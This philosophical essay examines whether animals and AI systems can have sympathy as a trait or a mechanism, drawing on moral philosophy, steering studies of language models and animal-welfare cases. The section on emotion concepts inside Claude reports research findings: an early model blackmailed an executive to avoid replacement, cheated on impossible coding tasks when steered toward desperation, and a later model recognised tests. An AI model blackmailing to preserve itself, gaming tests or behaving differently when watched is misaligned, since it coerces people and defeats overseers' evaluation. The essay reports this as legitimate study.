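One of Véliz's two replies to functionalists is that programmers can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons. A machine told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmers could add an exception for vaccines, but the machine would go wrong again in the next case they had not foreseen. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a machine that always behaves as a moral person would, but it doesn't show that such a machine would lack moral reasons.

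Her other reply, which she considers more important, is that people who design and use harmful algorithms will escape blame if we treat the algorithms as moral agents. This is a reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it isn't evidence about whether they are. It is also a weaker objection to calling a machine sympathetic, since we can do that without holding the machine responsible.

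Véliz also wrote in 2021 that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This contrast is less clear now that people routinely get chatbots to change their answers by arguing with them. Véliz could reply that the argument is just another input to the program, but arguments are also inputs to human brains. To explain the difference, she would have to say that people *feel* the pull of a reason, which again relies on the premise that functionalists deny.

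### Morality without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid the question of feeling by defending what they call "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can adapt. Such an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil.

To defend this, they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as the right beliefs and aims. Their sense of "accountability" is therefore much weaker than the usual one.

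Floridi and Sanders count search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents, even though the search is a game to the dogs and so they are not responsible for the lives they save. On this theory, a dog that digs through rubble for fun is just as much a moral agent as one that digs out of concern for the person underneath. We can therefore use the theory to show that a machine does good, but not to tell whether it is sympathetic.

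Véliz objects that we can't identify a moral agent without judging it to be responsible. Rowlands could not accept this objection, because it would rule out animals that act for moral reasons without being responsible. A better objection for his purposes is that something can be the source of a good outcome without acting for a good reason.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) set a higher standard for agency in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They think that a bacterium swimming towards food is an agent because it acts to keep itself alive, but that current AI systems are not agents because their designers set their objectives.

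Formosa and colleagues consider how a future system might have a limited kind of moral agency without consciousness. A toaster with a warning light is not a moral agent, even if its designer added the light to protect people. A toaster that switched on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people would be closer to one, provided it could also work out what to do in a wide range of new situations. A system might manage this by learning from examples while explicit ethical principles filter what it learns. Formosa and colleagues admit that the result might only look like moral deliberation, and they explore the possibility of such agency without arguing that it is real. In their view, such a system would be a moral agent but not a moral patient, because only conscious beings can be moral patients. Véliz thinks every moral agent is also a moral patient.

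Semler distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A "deontic" moral agent can do wrong, which requires acting intentionally and having moral concepts. A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame, which requires understanding moral reasons and responding to them. Lennie, the strong, childlike farmhand in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, is Semler's example of someone who can do wrong without being responsible. Neither kind of agent has to be conscious, but Semler thinks today's AI systems are neither kind, because they have no beliefs or intentions and so do not act intentionally.

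Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis from the University of Leeds, requires moral agents to have intentional states, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous. Gudmunsen rejects consciousness as a further condition because people can judge whether non-humans are moral agents without knowing whether they are conscious. But people can use a word competently without knowing what makes it apply, as they did with "water" long before anyone knew that water contained hydrogen. Gudmunsen considers and rejects this type of objection. A more specific problem is that people disagree so much about which non-humans are moral agents that it's hard to say how competent their judgments are.

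Gudmunsen thinks that existing AI systems fail because they are not autonomous. A system that takes its moral answers from its designers is deferring to them, even if every answer is right. In the thesis, Gudmunsen proposes letting digital organisms evolve in a simulated world until they respond to one another about as well as chimpanzees do. Designers could then extract the part of an organism that responds to moral reasons, the "moral module", and connect it to software that translates real situations into the terms of the simulation. A language model could supply the concepts that chimpanzees lack. Gudmunsen acknowledges that the proposal is speculative.

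Gudmunsen's view of designed systems is more useful for thinking about sympathy. On this view, such a system could in principle respond adequately to moral reasons without being responsible. It would then be a moral subject in Rowlands's sense, as Rowlands thinks Grace may be. The system might have no feelings, but that need not stop it from acting for moral reasons if Véliz's first premise is false.

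### Appearances and psychopaths

In *Moral Appearances* (2010), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh raises the worry that a robot that followed moral rules without emotion would resemble a psychopath, and might be dangerous for the same reason. But he thinks robots may one day learn to appear to have emotions, and that this could be enough to make them "quasi-moral". People can't observe one another's emotions directly either, so human morality also relies on appearances.

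Semler objects that we can rely on appearances with other people because we already know that they have feelings. We can use a friend's expression to work out which feeling she has, but we don't know whether a robot has any feelings at all.

The comparison with psychopaths also creates a problem for Coeckelbergh's solution. Some psychopaths are good at seeming remorseful, which makes them more dangerous. A robot that seems sympathetic is safe only if it also behaves well when nobody is watching, and then it is safe because of how it behaves rather than because it appears to have emotions.

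On the other hand, the comparison between robots and psychopaths may be unfair. A psychopath's indifference to others is dangerous partly because he wants things, such as money or excitement, that he may harm them to get. A machine might have no such desires, but it could still do harm while pursuing a goal that someone had given it, with no concern for others to hold it back.

Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that making algorithms more intelligent won't make them moral agents, since psychopaths can be very intelligent without caring about anyone. Psychopaths can also feel pleasure and pain, so sentience alone doesn't produce concern for others either. She adds that the more pain psychopaths can tolerate, the more callous they tend to be, and suggests that insensitivity to their own pain may make them less sensitive to other people's. This fits her theory, but a general dullness of emotion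 might explain both the pain tolerance and the callousness.

### A system that comforts people

A chatbot might talk to thousands of distressed people every night, almost always find something helpful to say, and recognise when someone would rather be left alone. On a purely behavioural view of traits, it would be sympathetic, with a longer record of sympathetic behaviour than any nurse. But Block's look-up machine, which only retrieves stored replies, could have the same record. This is a good reason to think that sympathy requires more than behaviour.

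On Rowlands's richer view, compassion is a virtue that includes fitting judgments and emotions. Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) explain in *Computer says "No"* why comforting people well requires judgment. Suppose a woman is angry because her boss denied her a promotion she deserved, and did so because of her gender. If a chatbot calms her down, she will feel better, but she may no longer want to complain. A good friend might encourage her anger instead, especially if she rarely stands up for herself. The friend would have to judge whether her anger is justified and what kind of person she is.

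Curry and Cercas Curry argue that a chatbot can't make such judgments because it can't understand the emotion. They offer no experiment to support this, and a functionalist would want to test whether the chatbot can distinguish justified anger from unjustified anger. They also argue that a chatbot's empathy is only a performance, because real empathy requires sharing the other's emotion. This matters less for sympathy, since a nurse can be concerned about a panicking patient without panicking herself.

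It is harder to say whether the chatbot has fitting emotions. Rowlands's definition of a morally laden emotion does not mention how the emotion feels. Semler thinks future machines could have the cognitive part of an emotion, which includes representing something as bad and being disposed to act accordingly. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess make a similar argument about guilt in corporations. After an oil spill, for example, a corporation could accept that it was responsible, criticise itself, pay compensation and change its procedures. Semler agrees that this gives us much of what we want from guilt, but thinks we also want someone to feel bad about the spill. A person in distress may likewise want someone to feel for them, even if the chatbot gives excellent advice.

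On the virtue view, whether the chatbot can be sympathetic depends on whether an emotion without feeling is still an emotion. The answer on the mechanism view depends similarly on whether feeling is essential to the mechanism. If it is, as in Hume's account, the chatbot has no sympathy. But feeling may be only one way to realise the mechanism, just as weak molecular bonds are only one way to make something fragile. In that case the chatbot could be sympathetic, provided its inner process is organised in the right way.

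Two versions of the chatbot illustrate what this would involve. One is designed to reduce signs of distress in users' messages, so a user who pretends to feel better satisfies that goal as well as one who really does. The other represents the user's situation as bad and aims to improve it. If she writes that she is fine but has not slept for three days, it asks about her sleep. It also tells her unwelcome things when she needs to hear them, even though she may give the conversation a lower rating. The two versions might behave alike in most conversations, as agents A and B did when escape was hard. But only the second has anything like concern, and this difference does not depend on whether either can feel.

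Semler argues that even the second version could not be a friend, because friendship requires feelings on both sides. In Semler's example, Bert pretends to love Ernie but does not care about him at all. Ernie's love is real, but the relationship is not what he thinks it is. Many users of Replika, an AI companion app, are not deceived in this way, because they know that it feels nothing. Semler compares their affection to a fan's love for a celebrity, which is sincere but one-sided. Semler also cites research suggesting that AI companions can improve their users' wellbeing, even if they are not friends.

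### Machines with something to lose

If sympathy requires feeling, engineers might try to build machines that feel. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argue in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023) that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on getting machines to recognise emotions and act as if they share them. They think this risks producing machines that, like sociopaths, can read other people without caring about them. They propose making machines vulnerable, so that things can go well or badly for the machines themselves.

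The proposal, which Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio co-wrote, builds on their earlier work on robots that regulate their own condition as living things do. Such a robot might have soft skin with sensors that detect rips, and it would have to keep its temperature and energy within safe limits. It could then use its own states to model those of others, so that signs of damage to a person would affect it somewhat as damage to itself would. Hume and de Waal describe something similar in animals, and Church's experiment with rats and electric shocks is consistent with this.

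One objection is that a machine can regulate its condition without feeling anything, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without feeling the cold. Véliz similarly argues that describing an AI system's goals, such as protecting itself or acquiring resources, as "drives" does not show that the system feels any pull towards them. She thinks machines would probably need bodies like ours to feel, but a body may not be enough.

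Even if the robot felt distress at a person's injury, it might not be concerned about the person. It might feel only personal distress, which it could relieve by turning its camera away. Its vulnerability would also give it a reason to put its own safety first. Christov-Moore and colleagues would need to give the robot some equivalent of the step from contagion to concern, which remains poorly understood even in animals.

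A robot might also share some states more easily than others. If similarity strengthens empathy, as Hume and de Waal think, a robot that fears torn skin and an empty battery might respond more readily to another robot than to a grieving widow. Curry and Cercas Curry raise a related worry that robots that assist people might help some more than others, because human empathy is biased in this way.

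The ethical objection is that if this machine worked, it could suffer. Curry and Cercas Curry agree with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson that people have a duty not to create sentient machines. If Semler is right, there is also less reason to take the risk. Affective empathy, which involves feeling what others feel, can make a being responsive to their suffering, but a machine might become responsive through understanding alone.

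## What measurements of language models show about traits and mechanisms

Researchers can send a language model the same message many times, record what happens inside it while it replies, and alter that internal activity. No one could run comparable experiments on the elephant Grace, such as repeating her evening with Eleanor a hundred times or reducing her concern to see whether she would still stay. Most studies of language models so far concern general personality traits or emotions such as desperation. The few that come closer to sympathy mostly measure how warm a reply sounds.

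### Reading and altering inner states

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text through a few dozen layers of calculation. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, work a little like map coordinates.

Suppose researchers record the activations at one layer for 100 comforting replies and 100 cold ones. If they subtract the average list for the cold replies from the average list for the comforting ones, they get a direction in activation space:

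*v* = (average of *h* over the comforting replies) − (average of *h* over the cold replies),

where *h* is the list of activations. On the map, *v* would be an arrow from the middle of the cold replies to the middle of the comforting ones. Researchers can check how far along this direction the activations for a new text lie, which they call probing. They can also steer the model, by adding a multiple of *v* to its activations while it writes:

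*h* → *h* + *αv*.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards comforting replies and a negative *α* pushes it towards cold ones.

Steering is the better test of causes, because a direction may track warmth in the replies without helping to produce it. If adding *v* makes the replies warmer, *v* does affect them. But comforting replies may also be longer than cold ones, or contain more questions, and *v* may largely reflect those differences.

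### Personality tests for models

The simplest way to look for a trait is with a questionnaire, as psychologists do with people. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation. They then tested whether the answers predicted what the models did in tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model decided how many cards to turn over when some carried penalties. Another tested whether a model that had answered a moral dilemma would give in when shown the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

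The answers predicted poorly how the models behaved in the tasks. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the direction that research on humans would predict, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only one of them, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, did clearly better than chance.

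Han and colleagues also instructed the models to play an agreeable character. The models' questionnaire answers strongly predicted which of them had received this instruction (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but how often they gave in to users did not (0.03, indistinguishable from zero). With other wordings of the instruction, the coefficient for giving in reached at most 0.32, still far below those for the questionnaire.

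None of this measured sympathy. Agreeableness is the closest Big Five trait, since its questionnaire includes items on kindness and coldness, but giving in to someone's opinion is not a kindness, and a sympathetic adviser would often hold firm. The study shows that we can learn little about a model's behaviour from its description of itself, but this doesn't establish whether the behaviour is stable.

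Finding out whether a model has a stable trait would require recording what it does in many kinds of situation, as researchers did for the if-then profiles from the summer camp. Han and colleagues put each question to each model 27 times, with small variations in the instructions and in how much randomness the model used. This shows how much a model's answers to the same question vary, but not how it would behave in other kinds of situation.

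### Directions for empathy

Researchers can also look for the mechanism directly instead of using a questionnaire. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). They used replies that Reddit users had written to people in distress. Earlier researchers had scored each reply from 0 to 2 on three scales: emotional reactions (expressions of warmth or concern), interpretations (showing an understanding of the other person's situation) and explorations (questions that invite the person to say more). The scale for emotional reactions comes closest to sympathy, though it scores only what the reply expresses.

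For each scale, Ha and colleagues took 100 replies that scored at least 1 and 100 that scored 0, and subtracted the averages as described above. Adding the direction for emotional reactions raised the models' average score on that scale by about 0.1, from roughly 1. Subtracting it lowered the score by 0.22 to 0.29. The scores came from an automatic classifier, and those from a second judge, GPT-5-mini, changed in the same directions.

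The three directions were not independent. When the researchers pushed the models towards asking questions, all three models expressed less warmth, perhaps because the questions took up the space. Pushing Qwen along its direction for emotional reactions increased its questions slightly more than its emotional reactions. So a researcher cannot turn "empathy" in these models up or down as a single quantity. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, which are not sympathy either. Ha and colleagues criticise the paper for treating each trait as a single, independent axis.

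Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, used the same scales with Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma, and is more pessimistic. The directions were easy to detect but had little effect on the replies. Adding as much of the emotional direction as the design allowed raised the warmth score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. Even the increase in Qwen was only about a quarter of the difference between its replies to emotional and neutral messages.

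Jisun also tested whether human readers would notice the change. Six volunteers first compared pairs of replies that Jisun had written to differ in warmth. They chose the intended reply 23 times out of 42, close to chance, so their judgments of the steered replies could not show whether readers notice the change. Jisun concedes that the scores could reflect a warmer manner of speaking rather than added empathy.

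These effects may be weak partly because of the steering method. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Jisun, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) reports better results from altering activations only at selected places in the model, and human raters noticed the difference. But this study, too, examined how a model talks.

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, studied something closer to sympathetic behaviour, "empathy in action", defined as the willingness to abandon a task to meet someone's need. In one scenario, the model has to collect coins as efficiently as possible and comes across someone being harassed. When Cadile steered Qwen away from empathy, it noted the harassment but added that "my priority remains task completion". When Cadile steered it towards empathy, it said it would intervene.

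By Cadile's count, steering succeeded in about 65 percent of cases for Qwen and 62 percent for Phi-3, a smaller model from Microsoft. Steering towards empathy succeeded in 94 percent of cases for Dolphin, a version of Llama without safety training, but steering away from empathy made Dolphin produce empty replies or repeat one word.

These figures rest on five replies per condition in three scenarios. Cadile also noticed that the probe gave every text in one test a negative score, though the empathic texts scored less negatively, and suggests that the direction may represent "absence of task focus" rather than the presence of empathy. Steering could make a model stop collecting coins without making it more responsive to the victim. One could test this by replacing the victim with something entertaining but unimportant, such as a juggler. If steering also makes the model abandon the coins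 for the juggler, the direction has little to do with sympathy.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed study of emotions in a language model, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "loving". They averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions, which gave them 171 directions, or "emotion vectors". They did not set out to study sympathy, and the closest emotion to it that they steered the model with in detail is "loving".

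The researchers' largest effects concern desperation. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Steering it towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72 percent, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it to zero. The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that no honest solution could complete. It cheated about 5 percent of the time when they steered it strongly against "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when they steered it strongly towards it. Altering an inner state therefore changed what the model did as well as how it sounded. The text of some cheating runs showed no sign of desperation, so a reader could not always have guessed the state from the words.

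In one test, the "loving" vector became more active just before Claude's reply in all eight conversations, whether the user was nervous, rude or bored. But steering Claude towards "loving" could make its replies worse. One user wrote that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were now afraid to paint. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidences can look like predictions. With strong steering towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint healing and hope. Steering away from "loving" produced a blunter version of the unsteered reply.

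Someone concerned about this user would want them to stop believing they could foresee floods. The "loving" vector causes warmth, but here the warmth did not benefit the user. The steered model resembles the chatbot in the previous section that aims only to reduce signs of distress. However, the steering was twice as strong as in the blackmail example, so this result may tell us little about what the vector does at ordinary levels.

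Other results suggest that the model does more than copy the user's emotion. Across the eight conversations, the emotions active at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with those active just before Claude's reply. In another test, a cheerful user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. Like Hume's sleeper in the path of the horses, this user had no distress to copy, so the model must have been responding to the danger. But this doesn't show that the model was concerned about the user, because a novelist describing such a scene also has fear in mind without being concerned about anyone.

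Critics have questioned how much these vectors show. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) replaces the language model with fixed word vectors, lists of numbers that stay the same for each word in every context. Averaging these lists was also enough to detect a text's emotion, even when the text never named it. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest contains many words that usually appear near "desperate". Detecting an emotion in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model has a rich concept of it. This criticism does not affect the steering results, and it does not easily explain the Tylenol result, because the two messages differ by a single digit.

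*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that the vectors affect Claude's output, but argues that they do not reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation as emotions do in animals. A frightened rat, for example, stops eating and looks for a way out. The rise in blackmail looks somewhat like a change in motivation, but the Anthropic study did not test whether the vector changes everything else that desperation changes in an animal. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the Anthropic results as evidence of emotion *concepts*, not complete emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves say that nothing they found implies that Claude feels anything.

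### The network, the character and the conversation

If a model's replies are reliably sympathetic, the trait could belong to the network, to the character that the network plays, or only to the character as it appears in one conversation.

Sofroniew and colleagues compare the network to an author. Developers first train it to predict an enormous amount of human writing, which teaches it to write characters such as nurses and bullies equally well. They then train it to write the character of a helpful assistant, which Anthropic calls Claude. On this picture, being able to write a sympathetic character doesn't make the network sympathetic, just as being able to write a saintly prince didn't make Dostoevsky saintly. Aristotle might have said that the network has a faculty but not a state of character.

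The emotion vectors are consistent with this, because they are not specific to Claude. The network has one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for the emotions of the other speaker. The researchers found much the same directions when they replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". So the network represents the distinction between self and other that de Waal thought concern requires, but in the way an author keeps track of two characters.

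A trait should outlast a single conversation. Ha and colleagues began some conversations with Llama by telling it "You are a cynical person." This lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.55, a much larger change than steering produced. Telling it that it was an empathetic person raised the score by only about 0.18 and made its replies show less understanding of the user's situation. These personas are more like roles than traits, because a different first sentence would have produced a different persona.

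Even within a conversation, Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that stays active throughout. The emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. This doesn't rule out sympathy, because sympathy needn't be continuously active. A father's sympathy for his sick daughter also lies dormant during meetings. The network has access to everything earlier in the conversation, so it could recover the relevant emotion when needed.

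The assistant character is the most plausible bearer of a trait, because it appears in millions of conversations without special instructions. Training also seems to shape it generally. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that made it an assistant. After training, reflective and gloomy emotions were more active, and playful and enthusiastic ones were less active. The changes were similar for neutral and distressing questions (a correlation of 0.90), as we would expect if training had altered a lasting trait and not just taught the model how to answer certain questions.

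In one example, a user says they have stopped talking to friends and family because only the AI really listens. Before the assistant training, the model said it was honoured by the user's trust and then gently raised a concern. After the training, it immediately called the isolation a warning sign. The "empathetic" and "loving" vectors were highly active both times. Training seems to have changed how the character acts on its warmth more than how warm it is. However, this is one prompt, and the researchers were studying their own company's product. A gloomier character is also not necessarily more sympathetic.

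If the character has the trait, its causal basis is in the fixed numbers that training set in the network. The same change in behaviour can also have different inner causes. Ha and colleagues measured how personas shifted the activations and found that only about 3 percent of the shift (measured by its squared size) lay along their three empathy directions. There is some overlap, since three random directions among the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's activations would capture less than 0.1 percent on average. But giving Llama a cynical persona and subtracting the direction for emotional reactions make its replies colder in largely different ways. The two cold versions of Llama therefore have similar dispositions with different causal bases.

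### An escape test for language models

A direction in a model's activations that helps cause sympathetic replies might represent the concept of sympathy, which the model could use to write about anyone. It might instead represent the sympathy of whichever character is speaking. Or it might be part of something like concern, a state that represents this user's trouble as bad and moves the model to end it. We can't tell which from any of these studies.

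An experiment modelled on Batson's could help. Suppose a model is sorting orders for an online pharmacy when a customer starts sending frantic messages because her insulin has not arrived. The model can help her by arranging a courier, but then it will not finish the sorting. In half of the runs, it can also press a mute button that hides her messages for good, without any penalty. This is the easy escape. The researchers steer the model along the direction in half of the runs of each kind, and compare the results with those from the unsteered runs. They should see different changes depending on what the direction carries:

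| What the direction carries | Change when the model cannot mute her | Change when it can |
|---|---|---|
| Only the concept of sympathy | Warmer wording, no more help | Warmer wording, no more help |
| Something like personal distress | More help | More muting, little more help |
| Something like concern | More help | More help, no more muting |

Another customer could be cheerful because he does not know his insulin is lost. Steering should make the model more likely to help him too if the direction represents concern, but should make no difference if it represents a reaction to signs of distress, because he shows none. The juggler test would also help check whether steering simply makes the model less likely to keep sorting.

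Researchers could also remove the direction. As in the midazolam experiment with rats, they would have to check that the model was still capable of its tasks, such as sorting orders and booking couriers. They should also ask it what a kind person would do for the customer. If it answers correctly but no longer helps her, the direction cannot simply be the concept of sympathy, because the model still has the concept. The psychopaths Blair studied seemed to show a similar combination.

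Separating concern from a character's sympathy is harder. One way would be to have the model write a story about a callous pharmacy clerk while it serves the real customer. If steering also makes the fictional clerk kind, the direction probably applies to any character who is speaking, as Anthropic's emotion vectors seem to. If steering makes the model more helpful to the real customer but leaves the clerk as callous as before, the direction is more closely tied to the model's own goals.

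Unlike Dostoevsky's prince, the assistant can send someone insulin. This is a reason to doubt that its concern is fictional, even if, as a sceptic could say, the assistant is a character too. If its concern for the customer passed all these tests, it would be hard to say what was missing, except perhaps feeling.

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for the blackmail scenario because the final version recognised such tests so readily that it never blackmailed anyone. Batson's experiments are also well known, so a model's training data probably includes descriptions of them, and the model could imitate a good participant. Researchers would therefore need scenarios that do not resemble the published ones.

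Large samples are easy to get with language models. If unsteered models helped in 40 percent of runs and steered models in 60 percent, 200 runs of each would make the difference about four times its standard error. With 11 of each, as in Batson's groups, the same difference would be about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. The runs should also cover many kinds of trouble, because from 200 runs of the insulin scenario we would learn only how the models behave in that scenario.

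## What the distinction changes in treatment, training and harm

Someone who looks after a pig, a puppy or a chatbot has to decide how to treat it, whether or not anyone may blame it for what it does. For example, they have to decide whether it needs company and what to do if it hurts somebody. A thought experiment about a sow is the closest philosophers have come to asking whether these decisions depend on how we understand sympathy.

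### A sow who cannot reach the piglets

Susana Monsó, Judith Benz-Schwarzburg and Annika Bremhorst (2018), in *Animal Morality: What It Means and Why It Matters*, describe two versions of a sow named Sustitia. The first can feel pleasure and pain but cares only about herself. She lives in a stall where she can stand up and lie down but not walk about. The slatted floor injures her legs, her food gives her stomach ulcers, and when she gives birth she spends four weeks in an even narrower crate. These conditions harm her because they make her suffer. If she somehow enjoyed them, they would not harm her, though it might still be wrong to exploit her.

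The second Sustitia lives in the same stall, but a mechanism in her brain makes her distressed whenever she notices another pig in distress, and gives her an urge to comfort it. She repeatedly watches people dock piglets' tails without painkillers. When a piglet squeals, she wants to go to it, but the stall keeps her away. Monsó and her co-authors argue that the farm harms this sow both by making her suffer and by preventing her from acting on her sympathy.

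Their account of the second harm comes from the capabilities approach, which the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended to animals. A species' *basic* capabilities are the things its members are able to do and to be that are valuable in themselves and central to a flourishing life. Nussbaum counts forming attachments and caring for others among them. She thinks sentient animals are entitled to exercise their basic capabilities, and that anyone who thwarts them does harm. Monsó and colleagues argue that Sustitia's sympathy is also a basic capability, because they stipulate that it is innate to her species, and because it makes her feel bad about something that really is bad. They assume that Nussbaum's approach is correct, but think other theories of a good life would support the same conclusion.

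Suppose a rare mutation made Sustitia the only sympathetic sow in the world. If basic capabilities must be central to the species, it is hard to see how her sympathy could be one of them, since it would not be characteristic of pigs. But the stall would frustrate her just as much. To explain why this harms her, we would have to consider her own traits as well as those of pigs in general.

### What a hedonist would say

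Hedonists think that only pleasure is good for us and only suffering is bad. They could reply that being unable to comfort a piglet is itself unpleasant, so the supposed second harm is just more suffering. Monsó and colleagues admit that hedonists would reject the intuition behind the claim that the farm harms Sustitia twice. Their argument therefore depends more on cases in which the sow does not suffer.

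In one such case, Sustitia gets so used to squealing piglets that she stops minding. Hedonism seems to imply that this is good for her. Monsó and her co-authors think it harms her further, because her keepers have made a caring animal callous. They compare her to people who have been poor for so long that they no longer feel deprived. A third Sustitia has never felt distress at all, because someone altered her genes when she was an embryo. A real debate about a similar case began when breeders accidentally produced blind chickens that showed fewer signs of distress in crowded conditions. If only suffering harms animals, deliberately producing such chickens should seem harmless or even kind, but many people find the idea repugnant.

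Hedonists can explain part of this reaction. A sow who cannot care about others may also miss out on the pleasure of lying beside piglets she is fond of, which hedonists count as a harm, and her piglets lose something too. To test the disagreement properly, we would have to compare a sow who cares about others with one who doesn't, when both lives contain exactly the same pleasure and suffering. Monsó and her co-authors would say the caring sow has the better life. Hedonists would say the two lives are equally good for the sows, and that we prefer the caring sow because she is better for everyone around her.

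The hedonist reply is particularly strong in Sustitia's case because her sympathy consists only of distress and an urge to give comfort. Monsó and colleagues accept this and argue that the distress is valuable as part of caring, much as grief is part of loving someone who has died. This is plausible for a sow who can go to the piglet, but much less so for one who feels distressed many times a day and can never help. Opening the stall would be kinder than relieving her distress, but if nobody is going to open it, relieving her distress might still be a kindness.

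### Blocked, lost or never developed

The harm could be blocking a mechanism or damaging a trait. Monsó and colleagues consider whether sympathy is a mechanism that gives Sustitia the capability to care for others or a character trait that is itself a capability. They choose the second but say that "nothing turns on this largely terminological choice".

They are right about the sow who cannot reach the piglets. Her mechanism works, since she feels distress and an urge to help. She still has the trait too, just as a glass in thick packing is still fragile. She lacks only the opportunity to act. She would also not exercise her sympathy if no pig near her were ever in trouble, but then nobody would be thwarting it.

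The choice matters more when an animal has lost its sympathy, because how to help it depends on what caused the loss. Tulogdi and colleagues isolated young rats after weaning, which made them less helpful and sociable than normal rats. These deficits disappeared when the rats later lived with others, though their abnormal aggression remained. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also made rats less prosocial, but by damaging the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. An observer who looked only at how the rats treated one another might say that both groups had lost the same trait, but there is little reason to expect the company that helped the isolated rats to repair a damaged amygdala.

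An animal may also have a working mechanism but no chance to develop the trait. Farmers often regroup dairy cows by milk yield. Gutmann and colleagues found that cows form their closest relationships with companions they have known for a long time, so regrouping may leave a cow with no companion she knows well enough to care about. Access to other cows may seem enough if sympathy is only a mechanism, but if it is a trait that develops through relationships, she also needs the same companions year after year. Monsó and colleagues point out that even taking in a street dog may separate it from companions it cares about.

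Simoneau-Gilbert distinguishes subjective from objective harm. An animal suffers subjective harm when it feels pain or distress, or when something frustrates its desires. A sow who wants to comfort a piglet and cannot is harmed this way. Simoneau-Gilbert adapts another example from George Eliot's novel *Adam Bede*, in which a dog called Gyp looks up at his master Adam, expecting his supper. If Adam hit him instead, Gyp would suffer from the blow and perhaps also from being let down by someone he trusted.

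An animal suffers objective harm when it cannot exercise or develop its capacities, whether or not it minds. On this view, a sympathetic pig has a better life than an aggressive one, other things being equal. Simoneau-Gilbert suggests that sympathy could be valuable for its own sake if it is a character trait, whereas a mechanism seems valuable only for what it makes possible. But a hedonist could reject the idea of objective harm. Someone who accepts it could say that caring for others is what matters, and that this requires both the mechanism and the opportunity to use it.

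The trait reading matters more for objective harm than for subjective harm, which one evening of frustrated concern is enough to cause, even in an animal that is not usually sympathetic. Objective harm gives keepers a reason to do more than remove obstacles. Simoneau-Gilbert suggests that we may have a duty to help domesticated animals develop their moral capacities, for example by providing parks where dogs can run free and placing farm animals in sanctuaries. But an animal that becomes more sensitive to others' distress may also suffer more, so a good keeper would not simply try to make it as sensitive as possible.

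### What people think harmful animals deserve

People also treat animals differently depending on what they think the animals are like. *Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) reports that people grant less moral standing to animals they consider harmful.

The researchers ran four online surveys of Americans. According to Faunalytics' *Cruel Nature*, a summary for animal advocates, the first used photographs of wild and domesticated animals, and the second described an imaginary alien species. In both, perceived harmfulness lowered an animal's moral standing independently of how intelligent and how capable of feeling people thought it was. The third and fourth surveys were about a stray dog in the participant's neighbourhood. In the third, participants' judgements depended on whether the dog had a harmful disposition, not on whether it could act on it. The fourth varied how the dog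 behaved towards people and towards other dogs, and participants cared mainly about the danger to people.

The third survey suggests that people respond to what they think an animal's character is, as well as to the damage it might do. The surveys did not test whether people would be more forgiving if they knew that a dog growled because of an earache. This would be useful to test, because if they would be, describing the mechanism could protect an animal from the effects of a bad reputation.

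Faunalytics describes the participants as holding animals responsible for their dispositions. People may instead see less of a mind in harmful beings. In the six studies in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, participants thought that those who did harm had less agency, which statistically accounted for the lower moral standing participants gave them. These studies describe how people judge harmful beings, not how they should, and a wolf that kills sheep can feel as much pain as one that does not.

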